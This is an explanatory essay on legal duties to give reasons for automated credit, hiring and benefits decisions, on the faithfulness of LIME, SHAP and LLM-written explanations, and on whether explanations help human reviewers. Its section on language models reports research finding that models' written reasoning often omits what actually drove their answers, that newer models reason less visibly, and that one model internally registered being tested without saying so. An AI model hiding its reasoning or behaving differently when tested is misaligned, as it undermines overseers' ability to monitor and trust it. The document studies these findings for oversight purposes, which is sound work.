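### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require a lender that rejects an applicant to state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to do this. It may not simply say that she fell short of the required score or its internal standards. Federal regulators enforce the rule, and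 applicants can sue for damages.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that uses a scoring system must name factors the system actually scored, and may not leave out a principal reason even if the applicant would find it odd. A lender whose model penalises people for applying at two in the morning would have to say so. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. The invented lender could write "length of residence", and the applicant would have to guess that two years was too short. The commentary also suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

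The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates credit bureaus, requires a second notice when a lender, employer or insurer turns someone down wholly or partly because of a credit report. The notice must name the bureau and tell the person that she can get a free copy of her report and dispute any errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. The bureau must investigate a dispute, normally within 30 days. For the applicant with somebody else's missed payment on file, access to the report may be the most useful right, because it lets her see the data itself.

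In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of consumer lending, told lenders that using a model nobody could interpret would not excuse them from being specific. A later administration can withdraw that guidance, but the duty to be specific is in the regulation.

In November 2025 the Bureau proposed a different change to Regulation B. It would end claims based on disparate impact, in which a lender's rule harms one race or sex more than another even though the lender did not intend it to. The proposal would keep the duty to give reasons but make those reasons less useful. An applicant who learned that her short stay at an address had counted against her could no longer argue under Regulation B that the rule unlawfully disadvantages her ethnic group in practice.

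### California and Colorado

In 2025 California's privacy regulator went beyond credit, adopting rules on automated decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and health care. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A business must tell people in advance that it uses automated decision-making technology. On request, it must explain how the technology processed a person's data to produce its output, and how the business used that output in its decision. It must generally let people opt out, but in many cases it can instead offer an appeal to a human who can reverse the decision. The regulator and the state's attorney general enforce the rules. Much financial data is exempt because federal law already covers it.

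California's rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. For a decision to fall outside the rules, a human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A clerk who approves 200 recommendations an hour would be unlikely to meet these requirements.

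Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI in May 2024. As passed, it requires a deployer that makes an adverse decision about someone to disclose the reasons, how much the AI system contributed, and the type and source of the data it used. The person can correct wrong data and appeal. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

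Business groups objected to Colorado's 2024 law from the start, and the governor signed it expecting legislators to revise it. In 2025 the legislators could not agree on a revision and instead delayed the start date from February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it violates the right to free speech. The law's future was unsettled that spring, so the 2024 text is a better guide to what legislators wanted than to what companies in the state must now do.

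### How the duties compare

| Law | Does a human in the process remove the duty? | Are the reasons specific to the person? | Does a right to challenge come with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Usually, if the human has a real say | Yes | Yes, if the decision rests on a contract or consent |
| Consumer Credit Directive | No | Yes | Yes, a review of the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Yes | No |
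| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | No | Yes, the principal reasons | No appeal to the lender, but she can sue over a breach |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | No | Yes, her own report and score | Yes, against errors in the report |
| California's rules | Yes, if the human has a real say | Yes | Only where the business offers an appeal |
| Colorado's AI Act (2024 text) | Not if the system was a substantial factor | Yes | Yes, correction and appeal |

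The laws differ most over human involvement. The GDPR and the Californian rules address the dangers of automation itself, so there is much less reason to require an explanation when a competent person reviews the decision. American credit law requires an explanation when credit is refused, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Since most public-sector systems only advise a human, the American approach would cover far more of them than the other two would if legislators applied it outside credit.

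A 2016 French law lets citizens who receive an administrative decision based on an algorithm ask the public body how far the algorithm contributed, which data it processed, and which parameters and weights it applied to them. They can ask even if an official made the final decision, although there are exceptions for matters such as national security. A similar law in the UK would make it harder for DWP to withhold information about its model from claimants.

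A right to reasons does not always come with a right to challenge the decision. Under Article 86, a rejected job applicant can learn the main elements of the decision but must rely on other law, such as discrimination law, to overturn it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets a borrower dispute the data in her file but not the lender's judgment. If the file correctly records a missed payment, she cannot use the Act to argue that the lender gave it too much weight.

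### Do explanation methods fit these duties?

SmarterArticles describes three papers from 2026 that argue explainable AI does not deliver what the law requires. A systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber finds that most of the research meant to connect explainable AI with the law fails to do so. Łukasz Górski, a legal scholar in Poland, calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". A German team argues that, for mathematical reasons, the most popular methods cannot show a person whether the decision about her was wrong.

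The refused loan can be used to test these claims. Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and feature attribution seems to be the right tool because it ranks the inputs by how much they lowered the score. Under the official commentary, a lender may choose the reasons by comparing the applicant with either the average of all applicants or the average of those who only just passed.

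In the earlier example, the applicant's income counted against her when she was compared with the average applicant, but in her favour when she was compared with somebody who earned less and scored 430. Suppose that this second person is typical of those who only just pass. A lender using the average applicant for comparison could name income as a reason for refusal, while a lender using those who only just pass could not. Both lenders would comply, so the method fits the duty here, but the duty is loose enough to allow different explanations of the same refusal.

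The Court of Justice has suggested that, under the GDPR, a company could give a counterfactual explanation by telling someone how far different personal data would have changed the result. The invented lender could easily tell the applicant that she would have passed without the missed payment. At least one existing method can therefore produce the kind of statement the law asks for, so the claim that the methods and the law do not match is too strong if it denies this.

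The argument is stronger when applied to Article 86. An attribution can show how a candidate's work history affected her ranking, but not how the recruiter used that ranking, whether they read her application, or whether they would have rejected her anyway. The employer can explain the AI system's role only by keeping records of its own procedure. Colorado's requirement to disclose how far AI contributed to a decision raises the same problem. Companies that rely only on explanation software will not meet this part of the duty.

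The German team's point holds for false data, such as somebody else's missed payment, because an explanation can expose the mistake when the person supplies the missing knowledge. But an explanation cannot show her that the rule itself is mistaken, such as the ten points for each year at an address, because judging the rule takes data on many borrowers. The individual rights in the table do not give her that data.

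The European standard also entitles people to the procedure and principles "actually applied". The invented lender and SCHUFA can meet this condition because their scores are simple sums. A post-hoc explanation of a complex model may fall short, and an applicant cannot tell from the wording whether it does, even when the explanation is clear, specific and personal.

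## Do explanations show what the system really did?

Anyone who has the invented lender's formula can check its explanation of a refusal by redoing the sum. A lender with a more complex model has no such sum to publish, so it has to use a post-hoc method, of which LIME and SHAP are the best known. Both can describe a model accurately, but whoever runs them has to make choices that can change the reasons an applicant receives.

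### How LIME explains one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain any model without looking inside it. The name stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Applied to the refused applicant, the method works like this:

1. Make up many variations of her file, for example with a slightly higher income or no missed payment.
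2. Run each variation through the lender's model and record the score.
3. Give more weight to the variations that are closest to her real file.
4. Fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, that reproduces those scores as well as possible.
5. Report the weights in that formula as the explanation.

LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). Here f is the lender's model, L measures how badly g copies it, π sets how much each variation counts, and Ω penalises complexity. The method is therefore designed to give up some faithfulness to keep the explanation short.

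If the lender's model is itself a weighted sum, LIME loses almost nothing. Suppose, though, that the lender adds a bonus of 40 points for anyone who earns at least 32,000 euros. The applicant earns 30,000, so her score is still 380. If LIME tries only incomes within 1,000 euros of hers, it misses the bonus and reports that each extra 1,000 euros adds 4 points. She would conclude that she needs to earn 5,000 euros more to pass. If LIME spreads its variations evenly between 20,000 and 40,000 euros and weights them equally, the best straight line rises by about 7 points per 1,000 euros, and she would conclude that she needs about 3,000 more. An extra 2,000 would be enough, because the bonus, which neither explanation reveals, would take her to 428 points.

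Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If a model behaves irregularly even on cases close to the one being explained, there may be no simple explanation that describes it accurately. They point out that the software can estimate how closely its formula matches the model and show users that estimate. An applicant who saw a poor match would at least know not to rely on the explanation when planning her finances.

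### How Shapley values divide a score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on them in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. To explain a score, SHAP starts with a comparison applicant's file and replaces its values one at a time with the refused applicant's. It attributes to each input the change in the score when that input's value is replaced.

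For a plain weighted sum, the result is simple:

Attribution = weight × (applicant's value − comparison value)

The earlier comparison of the refused applicant with the average one used this formula. We could instead compare her with somebody who earns 45,000 euros, has no missed payments and has spent three years at one address. That person scores 510. The income attribution would then become 4 × (30 − 45) = −60, and the other attributions would change too.

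| Input | Compared with the average applicant (470 points) | Compared with the higher earner (510 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −20 | −60 |
| Missed payments | −30 | −60 |
| Years at address | −40 | −10 |
| Total | −90 | −130 |

Her years at the address have gone from the main reason to the least important, although her file and the formula are the same. Each column adds up exactly to the gap between her score and the comparison score, so both would pass a test of faithfulness.

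When inputs interact, the order of the replacements matters as well. Suppose the lender takes off a further 30 points if somebody has both a missed payment and less than three years at her address. The refused applicant's score falls to 350. Start again from the higher earner's file. If the missed payment goes in first, it costs 60 points, and the short stay then costs 10 points plus the 30-point penalty. If the short stay goes in first, it costs only 10, and the missed payment costs 90. Shapley's solution is to average over all possible orders, which gives −75 for the missed payment and −25 for the short stay. The general formula is:

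Attribution of input i = sum over S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [score with S and i − score with S]

S is each possible set of inputs that can go in before i, |S| is the number of inputs in that set, and n is the total number of inputs. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. With three inputs there are six orders, but with 20 there are about 2.4 quintillion, so software usually has to estimate the result.

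Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that divide a score additively, only Shapley values have three desirable properties. The attributions add up to the score, an input that is absent gets nothing, and an input's attribution never falls when the model changes to give that input more influence. The proof doesn't show that SHAP finds the one correct explanation, because it takes as given what the software puts in place of a missing input, and that replacement determines what the decision is compared with.

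*Do not explain without context* (2021) shows the same effect in a credit-scoring model. It explains one borrower's score in three ways, by comparing the borrower with all applicants, with only those who repaid, and with only those who defaulted. Each comparison produces a different set of attributions.

In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) measured how often the choice of comparison group changes the main reason given for refusing credit. They simulated credit records and compared each refused applicant with two groups of 50 people who had only just passed. They picked the first group at random and the second for having records that the model treated most like the applicant's. The main reason changed for 32% of the refused applicants. One of them had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. When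 this applicant was compared with the random group, the main reason was the overdue account. Everyone in the similar group had also fallen behind on an account, so the main reason became the applicant's use of credit. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large.

They had written the formula that generated the defaults, so they could also check how much the model's errors mattered. The model and the true formula gave the same main reason for 93% of applicants when the comparison group stayed the same. In this simulation, then, the choice of comparison group changed the reasons far more often than the model's errors did. The official commentary on Regulation B describes comparing an applicant with people at or slightly above the pass mark. Both groups fit that description, so a lender could not use the American rule to choose between them.

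Software can also go wrong by replacing one input but not related ones. A credit file may contain a card's limit, its balance and the percentage of the limit in use. Changing only the percentage produces a file that nobody could have, so we can learn little about real people from the model's score for it. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by replacing all three together, but then the applicant cannot learn from the explanation whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit.

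### When two methods give different reasons

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had run into explanations that disagreed. One interviewee described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

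Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on several models and datasets. One model predicted whether a defendant would fall into the high-risk group of COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The model had only seven inputs, yet in ten of the fifteen pairs of methods, the two methods ranked those inputs in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods disagreed more on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, which had 20 inputs.

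They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In about a third of the answers, people preferred a method because of its theory or because it was newer, and in another third they chose the explanation that fitted their intuition. Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. The group is small, but choosing by intuition is worrying however common it is. If a model does penalise people for applying at two in the morning, the faithful explanation will look strange, and a data scientist who trusts intuition will reject it.

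However, two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that most reported disagreements are between methods that calculate different quantities, so nobody should expect them to match. For the invented lender, a method that measures how much the score would move if an input changed by one unit puts missed payments first at 60 points each, years at the address next at 10, and income last at 4. SHAP, with the average applicant as the comparison, puts years at the address first. Both rankings are faithful to the formula. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking that two methods explain the same output and use the same comparison before concluding anything from a conflict. A data scientist can do that, but an applicant who receives a single list of reasons does not know which quantity it is based on.

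Better software will not entirely remove the conflict either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all of a short list of intuitively desirable properties.

Recent tests suggest that the most important reasons are more stable than the rest, at least when the comparison group stays the same. *XALIGN* (2026) found that, on the German loan data, two versions of SHAP and LIME showed similar patterns for the length and size of the loan and the state of the applicant's current account. The methods disagreed on whether some other values counted for or against the person. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of grouping a number such as age into bands. With three bands of equal width, SHAP's attributions typically shifted by about 5% of the total, which was enough to reorder the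 middle of the ranking but not the top. For many people, this happened while the prediction barely changed. LIME picks its variations at random, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations. With five or more bands, grouping changed LIME's explanations no more than running it again did.

An organisation can also change the reasons it gives without changing its decisions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different types of model that made the same predictions and found that the attributions differed. SHAP can be working correctly when this happens, because the models reach their results in different ways. A lender could therefore switch models, refuse the same people and give them different reasons.

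*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. That would reduce some confusion for data scientists, and it might produce models that are easier to approximate. It would not be enough for a regulator, because two methods can agree and both be wrong. The regulator would still have to change the inputs and see whether the model responds as the explanation implies. Providers have many choices in how they explain a system, so they can select or shape explanations that make it look good.

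### Should the model be simple in the first place?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that organisations should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain complex ones after the fact. She thinks these post-hoc explanations are likely to prolong bad practice and could cause serious harm. An explanation that matched a complex model in every case would have to be as complex as the model. If a simple explanation matched it in every case, the organisation could have used that explanation as its model from the start. If the explanation matches the model for only 90% of applicants, one in ten gets a false account and has no way of knowing it. Ribeiro and colleagues, who support post-hoc explanation, agree that only a complete description of a model can be completely faithful.

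Rudin gives the example of a set of rules that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that they are about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can see which rule applied to him. He can also see that the rules treat young men differently from young women, and he may want to challenge that difference.

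The usual objection to simple models is that they make more mistakes. Lundberg and Lee write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. Rudin replies in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial she co-wrote. She doubts that any high-stakes decision needs a black box, and observes that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

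The models that Krishna and colleagues trained for their comparison give some evidence on this. On the COMPAS data, logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum like the invented lender's formula, was right in 84% of cases, and so was a neural network. The German loan data gave these results:

| Model | Correct predictions, German loan data |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74% |
| Random forest | 75% |
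| Neural network | 70% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 69% |

The simple model was at most one percentage point less accurate. But the test group had only 200 people, so one point is two applicants. On the COMPAS data, the models predicted another system's risk rating, not whether anyone reoffended. Krishna and colleagues were studying explanations, not trying to make each model as accurate as possible, and a bank with millions of records might gain more from a complex model. These figures show that a complex model is not always more accurate, but they don't show how much accuracy a particular bank would lose by giving one up.

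Rudin's case is strongest where the data are already a table of meaningful figures, as in lending and benefits. A simple model can include interactions if someone writes them as rules, like the lender's 30-point penalty for a missed payment combined with a short stay. A points table for a medical scan or a letter is harder to imagine. Rudin does extend the argument beyond tables, however, by including computer vision among the areas where interpretable models could replace black boxes.

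Another reply is that an imperfect explanation can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right 94% of the time. Using LIME, they found that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program had learned a quirk of its data and would probably have failed elsewhere. The explanation only had to make a developer suspicious enough to check the data. A refused applicant cannot run follow-up tests, so she needs a more faithful explanation than the developer.

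Interpretable models also have limits. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can follow a weighted sum with hundreds or thousands of important inputs. Reviewers can still miss mistakes in a readable formula, and the formula does not settle which comparison is right, as the lender's formula shows. But if the lender publishes it, the applicant can work out the comparison she cares about instead of having to accept the lender's choice. Given the accuracy figures, it is also reasonable to ask an organisation that bases its decisions on tables of data to show that it tried a simple model first.

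### Language models that write their own reasons

Suppose the invented lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each applicant's bank statements and covering letter. The model recommends refusing one applicant and adds that her income is unstable. This explanation is easy to understand and may be true of her income, but the model produces its reasons in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing guarantees that they describe what led to the refusal. The recommendation may have depended on her postcode, for example.

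Researchers can test a model's written reasoning by planting a cause for its answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. These models are now old, and answering exam questions differs from deciding loan applications, but the results still show that a written reason isn't proof of how a model reached its answer.

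Newer models can do more without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A rationale that looks complete may therefore cover less of the work than it used to, although this does not show that the reasoning these models do write is false.

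Some researchers therefore try to read the model's internal activity. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one such method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A language model's internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers train one copy of the model to turn those numbers into a written description and another to turn the description back into numbers. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, the more information the description must have carried. When they used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although its written output never mentioned this.

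That is a concern for any regulator who plans to judge a system by testing it, since a model may behave differently in a test than in real use. But these descriptions are also post-hoc explanations. The training does not directly reward faithfulness, so a description can sound plausible and still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods for this reason.

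In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said it had moved away from its long-standing goal of fully explaining how neural networks work. That goal has proved difficult to achieve. Lindsey writes that the team now prioritizes research that could help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. The team has had more success turning models' internal activity into text. Anthropic uses such tools to monitor its models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

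Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, is less cautious. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most individual neurons, the basic units of these networks, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata found that modest design changes to an older image model made 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, where earlier researchers had found almost none. Even if the hypothesis is right, knowing what each neuron responds to does not by itself explain why a model refused a particular applicant.

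A lender that cannot look inside its language model can still test it by submitting the same application many times with each of two postcodes and comparing the number of refusals. Repetition is needed because a single pair of answers might differ by chance. This would show whether the postcode affects the decision, but such tests only detect causes that somebody thinks to test. The lender could also use the model only to extract the applicant's income, missed payments and years at her address from the documents, and use the published formula to do the scoring. The applicant could then check the three figures against her own papers and redo the calculation, without having to trust the model's stated reasons.

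## Do explanations help overseers catch the system's mistakes?

An applicant can guard against a bad decision by checking three figures against her own papers. Many organisations also have an overseer, an employee who reviews the system's output before anyone acts on it. Under the GDPR and California's rules, giving the overseer a real say in the decision can exempt the organisation from its duties on automated decisions. This exemption is reasonable only if the overseer notices when the system is wrong. An explanation should help with that. For example, if a clerk at the invented lender reads that a missed payment lowered the score, the clerk can look for that payment in the file.

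The overseer has to follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is known as overreliance. For yes-or-no decisions, the two tasks combine like this:

Correct decisions = (share of cases where the system is right × how often the overseer then follows it) + (share where it is wrong × how often the overseer then overrules it)

Suppose the system is right in 70% of cases. A clerk who follows 85% of its correct recommendations and overrules 40% of its wrong ones gets 71.5% of cases right (0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.40). A colleague who sees explanations follows 88% of the correct recommendations and overrules 33% of the wrong ones. The colleague also gets 71.5% right, but catches fewer of the system's mistakes. Most experiments report accuracy, which doesn't show this difference, yet an applicant whom the system has wrongly marked down depends entirely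 on the clerk overruling it.

### The average effect is small

Haag (2026) pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) The experiments used different tasks, so Haag converted each result into a standardised mean difference:

Standardised mean difference = (average score with explanations − average score without) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

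The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. If overseers get 70% of cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a standardised mean difference of 0.5 means explanations raise the average to 75%.

People who received AI advice with explanations outperformed people who worked unaided by 0.52, or about five points in this example. But that figure combines the effects of the advice and the explanation. When Haag compared explained advice with unexplained advice, the difference shrank to 0.09, or less than one point. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person given explanations would do better than about 54% of those given advice alone. This comparison covered 7,706 participants, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.16. Explanations therefore probably have an effect, but nearly all of the benefit comes from the advice.

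Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, checking for example whether researchers had assigned people to groups properly and how many participants they had excluded afterwards. The weaker the experiment, the better explanations appeared to work:

| Risk of bias | Explained advice compared with unexplained advice |
|---|---|
| High | 0.28 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| Low | 0.05 (not statistically significant) |

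The type of explanation made no clear difference. The estimates were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations by example and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could be due to chance. A lender cannot use these results to decide which type to show its reviewers.

Haag cautions that accuracy is only a partial measure because it leaves out factors such as how long people take and whether they trust the system to the right degree. It also combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. An average of 0.09 could therefore hide either an improvement or a decline in how well people catch mistakes.

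### Clinicians with a biased system

One trial, published in 2023, separated good advice from bad. The researchers gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw AI predictions for six more patients, three of them from a systematically biased model. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations based on the X-ray image. Their accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

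| | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model hurt clinicians' performance far more than the standard model helped it, and explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost. This recovery was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the trial does not rule out a useful benefit. Even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points worse off than with no AI. Regulatory guidance had recommended explanations to limit this kind of error.

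The clinicians were diagnosing patients on paper, and each saw only three biased predictions. Reviewers at a hospital might learn over months that a model is unreliable for certain patients, but the explanations were supposed to help before anyone had that experience.

### Fraud analysts and factory workers

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues report a test much closer to everyday work. A large online retailer uses a model to give each purchase a fraud score between 0 and 1,000. Software approves most purchases below 500 and declines most of those above 617, and human analysts review the ones in between. They can approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

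Three professional analysts reviewed 500 purchases using only the transaction data, another 500 with the model's score added, and 500 more with explanations from each of three methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. As a check, they also reviewed 500 with randomly chosen reasons and 500 with irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on the purchase's time stamp.

The score alone cut the analysts' average review from 79 seconds to 51. The explanations did not measurably improve their decisions, and two of the three methods slowed them down by about 15 seconds. Yet the share of decisions they felt certain about rose by more than ten percentage points. With the random reasons, they felt less confident but decided about as well as with the real ones. Asking the analysts whether the explanations helped would therefore have given their employer a misleading answer.

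Amarasinghe and colleagues also estimated what mistakes cost the retailer. They counted a missed fraud as three times the value of the purchase and a wrongly blocked sale as 0.8 times. By this measure, two analysts who each judge 80 out of 100 purchases correctly can cost the retailer different amounts. If every purchase is $100, an analyst who misses ten frauds and blocks ten honest customers costs it $3,800, while one who misses five and blocks 15 costs it $2,700. In the experiment, the score alone raised accuracy by about six points but barely reduced the losses, because the analysts still missed about half of the fraud.

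An earlier experiment by Sérgio Jesus and colleagues, with the same analysts and retailer, had found that explanations improved accuracy. But half of the purchases in that experiment were fraudulent, whereas the real rate among reviewed purchases was about 15%. A $10 mistake also counted as much as a $1,000 one. The later test is more realistic, but it had only three analysts. They also worked through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. For example, they may have learned to ignore the explanations by the time they got to the random reasons.

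Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) report much better results in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects. All saw an AI quality score for each board, and some, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap highlighting where the AI detected a possible fault. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with or without heatmaps.

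Senoner and colleagues mainly report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items and the share of sound items that people judge correctly. Otherwise a worker could score 86% by approving every board. With heatmaps it rose from 88.6% to 96.3% in the factory and from 79.1% to 83.8% among the radiologists. They also report how people responded to right and wrong advice:

| | Followed correct advice | Overruled wrong advice |
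|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 82.1% | 50.8% |

The factory workers improved at both tasks. The radiologists became more accurate even though they overruled less of the wrong advice. Radiologists with and without heatmaps both found about 90% of the lesions, and the heatmaps helped mainly by reducing false alarms. Fewer false alarms spare healthy patients unnecessary scans, but a hospital that looked only at accuracy could easily mistake this benefit for better detection of the AI's mistakes.

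The columns on wrong advice are based on only five images in each experiment that the AI got wrong, a count calculated from its reported error rates. The improvement in the factory is therefore about half an image per worker, though it is statistically significant. The decline among the radiologists is about a third of an image per person and may well be chance.

Expertise probably doesn't explain why heatmaps helped the factory workers so much when explanations didn't help the fraud analysts. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with untrained people online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, not much less than the 7.7 points for the workers.

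A more likely reason is that some groups could check the explanation more easily than others. The heatmap showed the worker where to look, and with a picture of a faultless board beside it, anyone could see within seconds whether a component was missing. An analyst who learns that the billing address raised the fraud score still doesn't know whether the customer is a fraudster. Radiologists are in between, since they can look at the highlighted area but may disagree about what a faint shadow means.

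The experiments differ in other ways too. The fraud analysts mostly saw purchases the model was unsure about, while the Siemens AI was right about 195 of 200 boards. Senoner and colleagues suggest that the clinicians in the earlier trial gained less from explanations because the biased predictions had lowered their trust in the AI. Nobody can say how much the ease of checking an explanation matters without an experiment that varies only that.

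If explanations help mainly when overseers can use them to check the system's answer, a lender can expect mixed results. An explanation that names a missed payment may help, because a clerk can check whether the payment belongs to the applicant. One that cites her two years at the same address may help less, because the clerk cannot check on the day of the application whether she will repay the loan.

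### Explanations that persuade

Language models can write a paragraph of fluent reasons for a score. These are easier to read than a list of attributions and may also be more persuasive, whether or not the advice is right.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants judged either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person's income was above a certain level. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that was right in about 70% of these cases. One group saw only the prediction, while the others also saw an explanation the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

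Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. People followed the AI more often when it gave explanations, but the increase was statistically significant only for the neutral ones. Marusich and colleagues then looked at right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only predictions were fairly good at telling which were right. Among those who also saw explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. This can leave accuracy unchanged, as in the example of the two clerks at the start of this section.

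Marusich and colleagues had not planned the analysis of right and wrong predictions in advance, so it needs repeating. Their participants were members of the public with no special knowledge of schools or incomes. Newer models might write better explanations. The researchers generated explanations with some of them, compared the texts and did not expect substantially different results, but they did not test these explanations on people.

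Experienced reviewers responded similarly in a field experiment reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). The 228 evaluators screened 48 new inventions and business ideas, either alone, with AI recommendations, or with AI recommendations and written reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, Lane and colleagues found that the reasons made evaluators rely more on the AI instead of strengthening their own judgment. They attribute this partly to the mental strain of fast screening. There were also signs that written reasons led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential.

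In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) reports on this research and writes that recommendations with explanations may lead to worse decisions than recommendations alone. Screening inventions has no obvious right answer, so a fluent argument is hard to resist. A caseworker with a few minutes to judge whether a benefit claim is credible faces much the same problem.

### Who feels responsible for the decision?

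Overreliance can be a sensible way to save effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua presents a model in which better AI gives people less reason to stay attentive, so a very good system with a bored human may do worse than a weaker system with an alert one. If a system makes one mistake in 20 cases, a clerk who reads every file closely will find that 19 needed no change. At one mistake in 200, close reading will seem even less worthwhile, although it matters just as much to an applicant who is wrongly refused.

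Explanations might counteract this by giving the clerk something to check, but they might also worsen it by making the system look trustworthy. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tried to measure both effects. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. About half of them also saw SHAP explanations. Matschak and colleagues deliberately made the AI wrong half the time and never told participants how they were doing.

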